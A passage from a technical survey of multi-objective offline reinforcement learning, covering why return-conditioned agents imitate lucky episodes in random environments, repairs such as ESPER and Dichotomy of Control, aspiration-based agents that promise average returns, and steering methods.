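Here $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the data contain action $a$ in state $s$, $P(\mathbf{R} \mid s, a)$ is how often the return $\mathbf{R}$ followed that action, and $P(\mathbf{R} \mid s)$ is how often it followed the state across all actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive this formula for one objective in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it for return vectors.

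The denominator is the same for every action, so an action's probability depends only on how common it is in the data and how often it led to exactly $\mathbf{R}$. The action's other returns do not affect this probability.

Suppose an agent chooses once between a gamble and a safe action. The gamble gives a return of (10, 10) with probability 0.1 and (0, 0) otherwise, while the safe action always gives (6, 6). The data contain 100 episodes of each.

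| Action | Episodes with (10, 10) | Episodes with (6, 6) | Episodes with (0, 0) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | 0 | 90 | (1, 1) |
| Safe | 0 | 100 | 0 | (6, 6) |

Only ten episodes match a target of (10, 10), and the agent gambled in all of them. The formula gives the gamble a probability of $0.5 \times 0.1 / 0.05 = 1$, so the trained agent always gambles and averages (1, 1). The safe action dominates this average. It also scores higher under ESR, 6 against 1, if the utility is the smaller total. The 90 losing episodes don't lower the probability of gambling because they are labeled (0, 0). More data would not help because the proportions would stay the same.

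A user could avoid the gamble by setting the target (6, 6), but the algorithm may never offer that target. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* labels each stored step with the return of its own episode, so after a single win its list of non-dominated returns would contain (10, 10) and leave out (6, 6). After 22 gambles, the chance of at least one win is about 90 percent. When the algorithm deletes episodes, it starts with the losing gambles because they are farthest from (10, 10), and this removes the evidence that the gamble can fail.

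When a task's outcomes are random, designers have to run the agent many times on each target and average the results. This would show that the target (10, 10) yields (1, 1) on average. But they would find (6, 6) only if they also tested targets that are dominated according to the list.

The same problem occurs in Space Traders. A trader who teleports both ways gets home with probability 0.7225 and takes no time, so a successful trip returns (1, 0), which dominates every other return in the task. After one such trip, the list contains only this return. An agent with this target always teleports and succeeds in 72 percent of trips, although the user requires 88 percent.

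### Luck in the middle of an episode

Bad luck can leave the agent with a target it can't reach. Suppose the gamble is followed by a second step, where the agent picks (3, 0), (0, 3) or (2, 2). A user who sets the target (12, 12) needs a win and then (2, 2). If the gamble loses, the remaining target is still (12, 12), but no second step in the data has that label, so the network's scores have no basis. An agent with an augmented state and a utility function doesn't have this problem, because its utility function also ranks poor totals. If the utility is the smaller of the two totals, the agent picks (2, 2).

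An agent that reaches its target by luck can pass up further reward. Suppose the first step gives (6, 6) or (0, 0) at random, and the agent then chooses between (3, 3) and nothing. If the target is (6, 6) and the first step gives (6, 6), the remaining target is (0, 0). In the recorded steps with that label, the agent took nothing, so the policy does the same and ends with (6, 6) instead of (9, 9).

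### When return conditioning provably works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent's average return can fall below its target. They consider a single objective, episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and unlimited data. The bound has three conditions:

- At least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes earned the target.
- At each step, the reward or the next state differs from its usual value with probability at most $\epsilon$.
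- The agent subtracts each reward from its target.

The shortfall is then at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

For example, if $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, an episode has 100 steps, and one in ten recorded episodes reached the target, the agent falls short of the target by at most 12, where the maximum return is 100.

The bound is too loose to be useful when the target was reached by luck, because $\alpha$ is about as small as $\epsilon$. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has one action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1, the shortfall is $1 - \epsilon$, so it grows as the task becomes more predictable. If we divide the rewards in the gamble example by ten, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $H = 1$, so the bound is 2.2, but the shortfall can't exceed 1. With several objectives, an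 episode has to match the whole target vector, so $\alpha$ will usually be smaller still.

Sometimes no target leads to good behaviour. In another example from the same paper, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one does so with probability 0.1. Both give 0 otherwise, and the good action appears in only a tenth of the data.

| Action | Share of data | Share of data that took it and earned 1 | Share of data that took it and earned 0 |
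|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Bad | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

With a target of 1, the agent picks each action half the time and averages 0.5. With a target of 0, it nearly always picks the bad action and averages 0.11. The best possible average is 0.9. A target of 1 is sensible here, but the agent treats a rare action that usually works and a common action that rarely works as equally good examples of how to reach it.

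#### A shortage of good episodes

Even in a deterministic task, recorded episodes that earned the target can be very rare. In an example from the same paper, the first action leads to one of two places. In the first place, one action earns a reward of 1 per step, but the recorded agent took it only a tenth of the time. In the second, one action earns 0.5, and the recorded agent took it half the time. Over $H$ steps, only the first place can bring a total above $H/2$, but fewer than one episode in $10^{H/2}$ has such a total. With 20 steps, that is fewer than one in ten billion.

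Methods that learn the value of each step, such as Q-learning, need only enough recorded examples of each individual action. They can also combine the good parts of two episodes, which return conditioning generally can't do. In the two-step task, a return-conditioned agent that has never tried a followed by d has no example for the target (10, 10), even if it has seen a and d separately, but a value-based method can add the two rewards.

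Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested return-conditioned agents with a simulated point that moves around a plane. The recorded agent wandered at random and drifted towards the top right. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, almost no recorded episode had a positive total, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to earn a positive total. They did well when the reward rose steadily towards the goal. All the paper's experiments use deterministic dynamics, so they are evidence about missing examples but not about luck.

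### Further rounds of training don't remove the error

Pareto Conditioned Networks keeps collecting new episodes with its latest policy, but this need not correct the error, as Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) prove in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a table instead of a network. If two goals require different actions with one step left, and either action has some chance of reaching either goal, the sequence of policies can't approach the best one, however many rounds it lasts.

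Their example has two goals, each equally likely to be the target, and two actions. Each action reaches its own goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal with probability 0.4. The best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the data contain both actions equally often, the formula gives the matching action a probability of only 0.6, so the agent succeeds with probability

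$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

The next round gives the same result, because the two goals together again produce equal numbers of both actions. Even if an agent starts with the best policy, its success rate drops from 0.6 to 0.52 after one round. Training relabels every episode with the goal it reached, so a failed attempt at one goal becomes an example for the other. Relabeling is harmless only if the wrong action can never reach the goal.

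Štrupl and colleagues (2025) prove that the agent stays close to the best policy if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In some random environments, however, a slight change in the probabilities can make the success rate jump. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent tested in one random environment will do about as well in a similar one.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes the failures to a mismatch between what counts as success in training and what the user cares about. In the gamble example, where success means earning (10, 10), return conditioning raises the success rate from 5 percent in the data to 10 percent but lowers the average return from (3.5, 3.5) to (1, 1). If the user cares only about the success rate, conditioning on success is an improvement, though a cautious one. In the task with payoffs of 1 and 0, the payoff is 1 in 18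 percent of episodes in the data and in 50 percent of the trained agent's episodes. The improvement is smallest when actions have little influence on the outcome, as in the example with two goals, where the agent does only two percentage points better than a coin toss.

### Averaging over luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, propose a method called ESPER, which labels episodes with an average return. It trains in three phases:

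1. A network reads each episode and assigns it to a cluster. Training rewards cluster labels that help predict the agent's actions, and penalises labels that help a second network predict the next state.
2. Another network learns the average return of the episodes in each cluster.
3. The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the average return of the episode's cluster.

The penalty in the first phase keeps information about luck out of the cluster labels. If one cluster contained only winning gambles, the second network could use its label to predict that the next gamble would win. The reward for predicting actions stops the first network from putting every episode in the same cluster.

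In the gamble example, clustering would ideally put the gambles in one cluster, with an average return of (1, 1), and the safe episodes in another, with an average of (6, 6). The return (10, 10) is then no longer a label, and (6, 6) is the only point on the front. This requires the losing gambles to be in the data. If the algorithm has deleted them, as Pareto Conditioned Networks tends to, the gamble's average will be too high.

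Cluster averages suit a user who applies SER, but they can mislead one who applies ESR. As with the medical treatments in the first section, the option with the better average may be worse in every episode. An ESR version could label each cluster with its average utility, but the policy would then need separate training for each utility function.

#### Three tasks with random outcomes

Paster and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for learning from recorded data hide the problem because they are deterministic or nearly so. They built three tasks that involve chance and compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and Conservative Q-Learning. The Decision Transformer is a return-conditioned policy from 2021 that takes the whole past episode as input. Conservative Q-Learning is a value-based method that deliberately underestimates the value of actions the data don't cover.

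In the gambling task, one of the three actions always pays 1, and a second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The data contain all three actions equally often, so with a target of 1 the return-conditioned agent takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17. In 20 percent of Connect Four games, the opponent never plays in the rightmost column, so some recorded games were won by stacking pieces there. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the agent gets 1 for making a tile of 128 and 0 otherwise.

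The table shows the best average return of each method over three runs. The maximum is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score may be 0.80, but the paper's text puts it at no more than 0.2. If 0.80 is correct, the Decision Transformer beat the value-based method on that task.

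In the game 2048, giving the Decision Transformer 20 times as much data did not improve its performance. ESPER's average returns matched its targets more closely as its data grew, and users could set its win rate anywhere from 30 to 80 percent.

Paster and colleagues list some weaknesses of ESPER. It needs a good model of the environment, and its results depend on training settings and on which clusters it happens to find. It also checks the labels only against the next state, so luck that affects only the reward can go undetected. Adding the accrued reward to the state should fix this, since a random reward then changes the next state.

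### Removing luck from the policy's input

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, replace the target return with a learned variable $z$, which summarises what happens in the rest of the episode. They require that $z$ contain no information about luck. Given the history so far and the agent's action, knowing $z$ must not help predict the reward or the next state:

$$\text{MI}(r_t;\, z \mid \text{history}, a_t) = 0 \qquad \text{MI}(s_{t+1};\, z \mid \text{history}, a_t) = 0$$

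Here MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. $z$ can still reveal which actions the agent will take. In practice, the algorithm adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a separate network can use $z$ to distinguish the actual rewards and next states from randomly drawn ones.

The algorithm also learns $V(z)$, the average return of episodes with a given $z$. To run the agent, it draws many values of $z$ that are plausible for the starting state and uses the one with the highest $V(z)$ for the whole episode, so the user doesn't need to know which returns are possible.

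Yang and colleagues prove that an agent given input $z$ earns $V(z)$ on average if the two conditions hold exactly, the data reflect the environment's true probabilities and the networks have no errors. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its actions, rewards and next states. Among the recorded episodes with a given $z$, the actions are as likely as under the trained policy, because the policy has learned to copy them. The rewards and next states are as likely as in the environment, because $z$ contains no information about luck. The agent therefore produces the same distribution of episodes as the data with that $z$.

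This argument also works for return vectors. If the distributions of episodes match, the average return vector and the average value of any utility function also match. A user could therefore pick the $z$ with the highest utility under either SER or ESR. Yang and colleagues didn't propose or test this.

The argument for ESR requires a policy that remembers the episode so far. Yang and colleagues give an example in which an agent makes two choices and the second state is the same whatever it chose first, as in the two-step task. Suppose $z$ groups the episodes of a followed by d with those of b followed by c. Their average return is (5.5, 5.5), and their average utility is 5.5 if utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals. A policy that sees only the state and $z$ chooses each action with equal probability, so all four plans are equally likely. Its average return is still (5.5, 5.5),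 but its average utility is only 2.75, because half its episodes end at (11, 0) or (0, 11). Adding the accrued reward to the state would let the policy recover the original pairs of actions.

Yang and colleagues use this example to argue that ESPER's main theorem is false. Their version of the theorem assumes a policy that sees only the current state, while Paster and colleagues state it for a policy that sees the whole history. The objection therefore applies to ESPER's simpler networks but not to the original theorem.

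Experiments support the method mainly where the data are poor. In the task with payoffs of 1 and 0, its average payoff was close to the best possible, while ordinary return conditioning chose both actions equally often. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid, Yang and colleagues replaced some of the recorded actions with random ones. With 30 percent random actions, the method did about as well as the Decision Transformer. With 70 percent, the Decision Transformer was little better than copying the data, but the new method still learned reasonable policies. On simulated robots with added noise, the method's advantage was larger on the harder tasks. Like other return-conditioned methods, it can't combine the good parts of different episodes.

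### Later repairs and tests with several objectives

Other repairs use predicted returns. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, describes a Decision Transformer that takes a value learned by Q-learning as input instead of the observed return. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) considers mobile networks, where fading radio signals make the reward random. One algorithm it covers first trains a critic to predict each action's expected return, because a high return in the data may be due to luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists imitating lucky episodes as a fundamental limitation of return conditioning.

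A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tests lucky targets with several objectives, though the search was not exhaustive. The closest evidence comes from the 2022 study of Belgium's lockdown, where agents missed their targets by more in the random epidemic than in the deterministic one. The randomness was mild, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where one lucky event can decide the outcome.

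Space Traders would be a harder test, because when a direct flight to B fails, the record doesn't show which route the trader would have taken home. Suppose a clustering method puts these failed trips in their own cluster. The cluster for flying direct and returning by the indirect route then contains only trips that reached B, all of which succeed, so its average is (1, −16) instead of the true (0.9, −14.5). To get the true average, the method has to divide the failed flights at random among the clusters for the three return routes, in proportion to how often the trader uses each one. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control can both assign episodes at random, but whether training would find the right proportions is untested.

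## Can an agent promise an average outcome and keep the promise?

An agent can keep a promised average if it knows how likely each next state is and which averages it can still achieve from there. The promise is the average return vector that its policy must produce from the current state to the end, and the agent tracks this instead of a target for the current episode.

Let $\mathbf{e}(s)$ be the promise at state $s$, and $\mathbf{e}(s,a)$ the promise once the agent has chosen action $a$ there. Without discounting, two equations connect them:

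$$\mathbf{e}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\mathbf{e}(s,a)$$

$$\mathbf{e}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[\mathbf{r}(s,a,s') + \mathbf{e}(s')\right]$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of the next state and $\mathbf{r}(s,a,s')$ is the expected reward for that transition. The second equation sets the promise for an action equal to the expected immediate reward plus the probability-weighted sum of the promises at the possible next states. Each promise must also be achievable, meaning that some policy starting in that state produces that average.

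Backward induction shows why this is enough. At the end of the episode, the promise is zero and no reward is left, so the agent keeps its promise. If the agent keeps every promise one step later, its average future return after action $a$ is the right-hand side of the second equation, which is $\mathbf{e}(s,a)$. Averaging over its actions gives $\mathbf{e}(s)$, so it keeps its promise at the current step too. Repeating the argument back to the first step proves that the agent keeps its initial promise.

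### A shopping trip with an unreliable bus

Suppose a robot buys fruit for a household, and its return vector is (apples, oranges). It can stay at home, walk to the market or take the bus. The bus gets there before closing time with probability 2/3, and otherwise the robot comes home with nothing. At the market it buys one of three crates, which contain (3, 3), (6, 3) or (3, 6).

The household wants an average of (3, 2.5) per trip, and the robot takes the bus. If the bus is late, the only achievable promise is (0, 0), so the promise at the market has to be (4.5, 3.75):

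$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,(4.5,\, 3.75) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(0,\, 0) = (3,\, 2.5)$$

The robot keeps this promise by buying (6, 3) with probability 1/2 and each of the other crates with probability 1/4. It buys more on the days it reaches the market to make up for the days it doesn't.

A return-conditioned robot subtracts the rewards it has actually received from its target. The bus ride brings no fruit, so its remaining target at the market is still (3, 2.5). If it buys the closest match, the (3, 3) crate, its average over all trips is only (2, 2).

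Subtraction satisfies the second equation. If the next target is always $\mathbf{e}(s,a) - \mathbf{r}$, then the reward plus the next target equals $\mathbf{e}(s,a)$ for every outcome, and therefore on average. But the new target may not be achievable. After a late bus, for example, the robot still has a target of (3, 2.5), which it can't reach because it has nowhere to buy fruit.

Random rewards cause the same problem. In the earlier task, a random first reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) is followed by a choice between (3, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5). An agent that subtracts the reward it received from a target of (5, 5) is left with (1, 5) or (5, 1), neither of which is achievable, and it averages (4.5, 4.5). An agent that promises an average of (5, 5) instead subtracts the expected reward of (2, 2) and keeps its promise by choosing (3, 3).

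If the remaining target stays achievable until the end, subtraction is the stronger method because the agent then hits its target in every episode and not just on average, which is what a user who applies ESR wants.

### Working out which promises are achievable

The equations don't specify how to choose the promises. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for choosing them in tasks with finitely many states, known probabilities and no way back to an earlier state. Any task of limited length meets the last condition if the state includes the step number.

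The user states a goal as an aspiration set, a convex set of acceptable average returns. For example, to get ten apples or oranges at no more than one euro each, the user specifies that the two fruit totals add up to ten and that the total cost is at most ten euros. Dima and colleagues call these totals evaluation metrics, because a higher value isn't always better.

Let $\mathcal{V}(s)$ be the set of average returns achievable from state $s$, and $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ the set achievable after action $a$. The algorithm could compute these sets backwards from the end of the task:

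$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[\mathbf{r}(s,a,s') + \mathcal{V}(s')\right]$$

To add two sets, we add every point of one to every point of the other. $\mathcal{V}(s)$ then contains every average that the agent can reach by mixing its actions. At the market, $\mathcal{V}$ is the triangle with corners (3, 3), (6, 3) and (3, 6). For the bus, $\mathcal{Q}$ is that triangle scaled by two-thirds, with corners (2, 2), (4, 2) and (2, 4). For the whole trip, $\mathcal{V}$ has corners (0, 0), (6, 3) and (3, 6).

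In larger tasks these sets have complicated shapes, so the algorithm replaces each with a simplex with one more corner than there are metrics (a triangle for two metrics, a tetrahedron for three). The corners are the average returns of a few deterministic reference policies. In the example, three policies are enough: stay at home, walk and buy (6, 3), or walk and buy (3, 6). Each policy also needs a rule for states it doesn't normally visit, so the first one buys (3, 3) if it is ever at the market.

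The agent can achieve every point in a simplex by choosing at random among the reference policies. The approximation therefore never includes a promise the agent couldn't keep, though it may exclude some that the agent could.

To find the reference policies, the algorithm picks an achievable point in the aspiration set and computes a policy whose average return lies in some direction from that point. It then looks for a policy whose average return lies on the opposite side, and continues until the returns surround the point. Dima and colleagues could not prove how many policies this takes. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight, in random tasks with ten steps. With $d$ metrics, the algorithm needed fewer than $2d+1$ policies on average, which is fewer than 17 for eight metrics.

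### Choosing an action and passing the promise on

At each state, the algorithm has a simplex and a current aspiration set. It selects an action as follows:

1. For each corner of the simplex, it lists the actions whose own simplices meet the line from the centre of the aspiration set to that corner.
2. It picks one candidate from each list and one free candidate from all the actions, by any rule the designer likes.
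3. For each candidate, it shifts the aspiration set until it fits inside that action's simplex, and shrinks it if necessary.
4. It computes probabilities for the candidates such that the mixture of their sets lies inside the current aspiration set. Among these, it takes the ones that give the free candidate the highest probability.
5. It draws an action and stores that action's aspiration set.

Suppose the aspiration set is the single point (1, 1), which is below what either the bus or walking can average. If the free candidate is the bus, its nearest promise in the direction of the triangle's centre is (2, 2), so the robot stays at home half the time to average (1, 1). If the free candidate is walking, the promise is (3, 3), and the robot walks with probability 1/3.

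After the action, the algorithm computes a promise for the next state. It writes the action's promise as a weighted average of the corners of the action's simplex, then applies the same weights to the corners of the next state's simplex. The promise (3, 2.5) for the bus is a quarter of (2, 2), half of (4, 2) and a quarter of (2, 4). The same weights on the market's corners give (4.5, 3.75), as before. Because each corner belongs to an actual policy, the averaging equation holds at every corner, so it also holds for any weighted average of corners.

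For a whole set, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, a short sketch of the method, applies the same rescaling to every point. Dima and colleagues point out that this can fail with more than one metric, because the agent may settle on different points after different outcomes, and their average can fall outside the original set. They instead give each next state a shifted copy of the set and shrink the copy where it doesn't fit, so an average of the copies stays inside the original.

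If the model of the task is correct and the aspiration set contains an achievable point, the policy's expected return is guaranteed to lie in the set. The preparation time is linear in the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state, and in practice seems to be linear in the number of metrics. Each decision then takes time linear in the number of actions and polynomial in the number of metrics. Averages add up from step to step, so an agent that only promises an average doesn't need the grid of accrued totals that makes RAVI slow with many objectives.

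The agent also needs no reward signal after deployment, because it updates its promise from the state it reaches, using values computed in advance. This is a practical advantage over the accrued-reward and return-conditioned agents, but the agent needs a model.

An agent can keep its promise on average and still produce very uneven results. If the household wants an average of (3, 3), the robot can walk every day and buy the crate with exactly (3, 3). It can also take the bus and buy one of the larger crates at random, which gives the same average but leaves the household without fruit on a third of days. Dima and colleagues suggest using the freedom to choose candidates to prefer actions with a low variance in the total, which the algorithm can compute recursively.

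### Older ways to reach an average

The simplest way to achieve a promised average is a mixture policy. Two methods from 2009 build such mixtures for episodic tasks from deterministic policies learned with weighted sums. For a target of (3, 2.5), the robot stays at home with probability 7/18, walks and buys (6, 3) with probability 7/18, and walks and buys (3, 6) with probability 4/18. It draws once at the start, so it has no promise to pass on to later steps. However, the outcomes of individual trips vary widely, as with the mixture in Space Traders.

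Some algorithms store links between promises. *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons* (d'Almeida and Mossé, 2026) describes two earlier methods that learn many policies at once. Pareto Q-learning subtracts the observed reward from the target and searches for a stored vector that matches the remainder. MPQ-learning gives every stored vector an index and records which vector it leads to. The paper's own method extends MPQ-learning with a table that gives the next action and label for each combination of state, action, label and next state. A trader who promises a success rate of 0.9 and an average time of 14.5 would find an entry for arriving at B with the promise (1, −10) and would take the indirect route home, following the deterministic policy that ordinary Q-learning missed.

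Steering methods control the long-run average. Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a heater and a cooler. The cooler always brings the temperature below the desired range and the heater always brings it above, so the temperature can't stay in the range. The controller can still keep the average in the range by turning on the cooler whenever the average so far is too high and the heater whenever it is too low.

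With several objectives, the target is a region, and the agent has to return regularly to some reference state. At each return, it computes its average reward so far. If the average is outside the region, the agent finds the nearest point of the region and, until its next return, follows the policy that earns the most in the direction from the average to that point.

For example, suppose the robot has averaged (2.4, 2.5) over ten trips and its target is (3, 2.5). It needs more apples, so it walks to the market and buys (6, 3). The new average is about (2.73, 2.55). Like the return-conditioned robot, it reacts to what happened, but it always has another trip on which to correct an error. Subtracting rewards from the target within one episode fails when the episode ends before the robot can make that correction.

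Mannor and Shimkin's results hold even when the environment includes an opponent who may behave in any way. A promise, by contrast, depends on fixed and known probabilities. The average approaches a convex region if, in every direction, the agent can guarantee an average at least as far along as the region's nearest edge. Their first learning algorithm covers the possible directions with a finite set and learns a separate policy for each direction in it. It needs at most a constant times $(2M/\epsilon)^k$ directions, where $k$ is the number of objectives, $M$ bounds the size of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error. With $M = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that factor is 400 for two objectives and 3.2 million for five.

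The reference state is a restriction because the designer has to know a state that the agent will revisit. *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017) compares two algorithms that switch between policies to reach a target point. W-steering adapts the older approach and relies on known reference states, while Q-steering can work without them. Both did substantially better than fixed deterministic policies, and Q-steering did significantly better than w-steering when the agent had no information about which states recur. A user could also view a plot of the Pareto front and move the target while the agent was learning. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) combines steering with policy gradient and replaces the single reference state with a set of states.

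### Why aim at a target instead of a maximum?

Dima and colleagues want to avoid maximisation for safety reasons. An agent that maximises an incomplete objective may take extreme actions or earn a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Many goals also don't require getting as much of something as possible. For example, a household that needs about 26 apples has no use for a thousand.

An agent can meet an average target without acting moderately. Suppose it must restore the pre-industrial climate, as measured by global mean temperature. A mixture policy could meet the target on average by randomizing between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues can avoid such extremes because it chooses again at every step and may pick moderate actions as candidates.

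Using an aspiration set also differs from satisficing. Satisficing accepts any result above some threshold, so a satisficing agent may still maximise. An aspiration set can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. Even if the initial set includes the maximum, shrinking the set at later steps can rule the maximum out.

The free candidate leaves room for other considerations, and Dima and colleagues propose several safety criteria for choosing it:

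- **Disordering potential** measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. It is the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, that any policy could give to the sequence of future states. If the three crates lead to three different final states, the market scores $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, and a state with only one possible future scores 0.
- **Deviation from a default policy** measures how far the agent departs from known behaviour, such as a policy learned by watching people do the task.

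They advise against minimising these scores outright, because that would be another form of optimisation. Their agent instead adds up each action's weighted scores into a single penalty, $L(a)$. It then draws its candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\beta L(a)}$, so a larger $\beta$ makes it avoid high-penalty actions more strongly. They argue that randomness itself gives some protection, since a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way, but this holds only if harmful actions are rare among the candidates.

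The paper tests the search for reference policies, and a supplement illustrates one run on a five-by-five grid, but no experiment tests whether these criteria make an agent safer. The criteria also rely on the agent having many ways to meet its target, and how many it has depends on the target. The robot can keep a promise of (1, 1) in many ways, but it can keep one of (6, 3) only by walking to the market and buying that crate every time. A user who picks a corner of the achievable set gets an agent that behaves like a maximiser.

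### When the agent has to learn what is achievable

The main objection to promises is that the agent must know its achievable sets, and its estimate of them is only as accurate as its model. Suppose the robot's model has the bus reaching the market two-thirds of the time, but it actually gets there half the time. The robot still promises (4.5, 3.75) at the market, and it averages (2.25, 1.88) overall instead of the (3, 2.5) it was asked for. It can't detect the error from a single trip. The household could correct for the error by setting each week's target according to how much fruit is left, which is a form of steering.

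Dima and colleagues say that an agent could learn the values of the reference policies by reinforcement learning, and that preliminary results with a single metric are encouraging. Experiments from an earlier two-month internship, supervised by their co-author Heitzig, show how hard this can be. The experiments adapted Q-learning to a single metric and a target average in three kinds of task: a bandit task, where the agent repeatedly picks among options with noisy rewards; a boat-racing grid; and an empty grid with an exit.

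The first version used a fixed level of ambition, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. In every state, the agent mixed its actions so that their expected value lay a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the lowest action value to the highest. The learned values converge for every $\lambda$, but users can't tell from $\lambda$ alone what average return to expect. In the bandit task, the average return rose in proportion to $\lambda$, but in one small example it was $20\lambda^2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ gave 5 out of a possible 20.

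The second version, aspiration rescaling, started from a target average. For each action, the agent learned the return it expected and the returns it would get if it took the lowest-valued or the highest-valued action at the next step. It worked out where the expected return lay between the other two, then gave the next state a target at the same relative position within that state's own range. If the robot counts only apples, the bus can average between 2 and 4, so a target of 3 is halfway. The market's range is 3 to 6, so its target is 4.5, the number of apples promised earlier.

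In theory, this update keeps the average in cases where subtraction fails. In one example, the target was 10 and the first reward was either 15 or 1, and an agent that subtracted rewards from its target averaged 12.5. In the experiments, however, subtraction was more stable, and blending the two updates worked well only when the blend was close to pure subtraction.

The reason is that rescaling needs three accurate value estimates. Ordinary Q-learning only has to rank the best action first, so it can choose correctly even when its estimates are far off. With rescaling, the estimates were too low early in training, so the target seemed out of reach and the agent chose the highest-valued actions. It overshot, and later in training it learned to avoid rewards near the end of each episode to bring the total back down. Subtraction tolerates errors better because the agent can tell from its remaining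 target when it has collected too much. The bandit task's many rounds probably gave it plenty of time to recover.

A third version trained the upper and lower bounds separately. After 100,000 steps on the bandit and boat-racing tasks, the underlying policies had settled but the value estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling had caught up with subtraction. On the empty grid, the method did poorly throughout. The proposed explanation, which the project did not test, is that the two bounds were learned from different parts of the grid, because one policy stayed in a corner while the other headed for the exit.

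The project then moved from learning to planning with a known model, which led to the 2024 algorithm. With several metrics, a learning agent would have to accurately estimate the corners of a simplex in every state it visits, a problem Dima and colleagues leave to future work.

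## Is a committed agent still multi-objective, or a scalar maximiser?

The designs described so far avoid dominated results by committing the agent to one utility function, one target return or one promised average. Coherence arguments, which writers on AI have taken from decision theory, suggest that these commitments are equivalent. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, summarises the usual claim that a system either maximises some utility function or throws away resources. If that is right, an agent that never ends at a dominated total has one objective, even if its rewards are vectors.

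The agent in these arguments is an expected-utility maximiser, meaning that it behaves as if it assigned a number to every outcome and always chose the option with the highest average number. For an agent with several objectives, the outcome is the return vector of an episode.

### One utility for each episode

An agent trained for ESR maximises expected utility, because ESR is the average utility of the return vectors. Adding the accrued reward to the state doesn't change this goal. It only lets designers convert the utility into an ordinary reward at each step.

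The agent maximises a single number, but it still has to track its accrued reward for each objective. If the utility is the smaller of the two totals, accrued rewards of (4, 0) and (0, 4) both have utility 0, but the agent should next favour the second objective in the first case and the first objective in the second.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine whether designers could replace the vector with a single reward for each state and action. They prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, two such rewards that rank every possible sequence of states and actions the same way give returns that differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. So a designer who wants an agent to maximise the logarithm of its return, for example to make it cautious, can't do so by rewriting the reward.

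Without discounting, two identical taxi rides that each earn a new reward of $x$ earn $2x$ in total, so the second ride can't be worth less than the first.

Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tasks shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state. The state then determines the total reward so far, so the reward can match any function of the return. They set this case aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward wouldn't work in a different one. The augmented state avoids both problems because it contains the total in any environment. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which assumes that the set of states stays the same.

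The memory is essential, contrary to a claim in Rodriguez-Soto (2026), *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. According to the paper, every continuous utility has an ESR-optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided that such policies can produce every return that policies with memory can. The task with a random first reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) is a counterexample. An agent that picks its second reward by coin toss can end at any of the possible totals, so the condition holds. But its average utility is 2, while an agent that remembers its first reward gets 4. The paper's proof only shows that a policy is optimal among those without memory.

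Rodriguez-Soto also describes "contradictory policies", which are optimal from the starting state but seem suboptimal later. In one example with utility $x^2 + y^2$, the agent first receives (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4).

| Judged from | Utility of choosing (0, 6) | Utility of choosing (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 37 | 41 |
| The second state, ignoring past reward | 36 | 32 |

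No policy is best from both points of view, and Rodriguez-Soto recommends that algorithms check for this conflict. But it arises only because the second calculation leaves out the reward the agent has already received. If the agent adds that reward, (1, 0), to both options at the second state, it again compares 37 with 41 and keeps to its plan.

### One utility for the average

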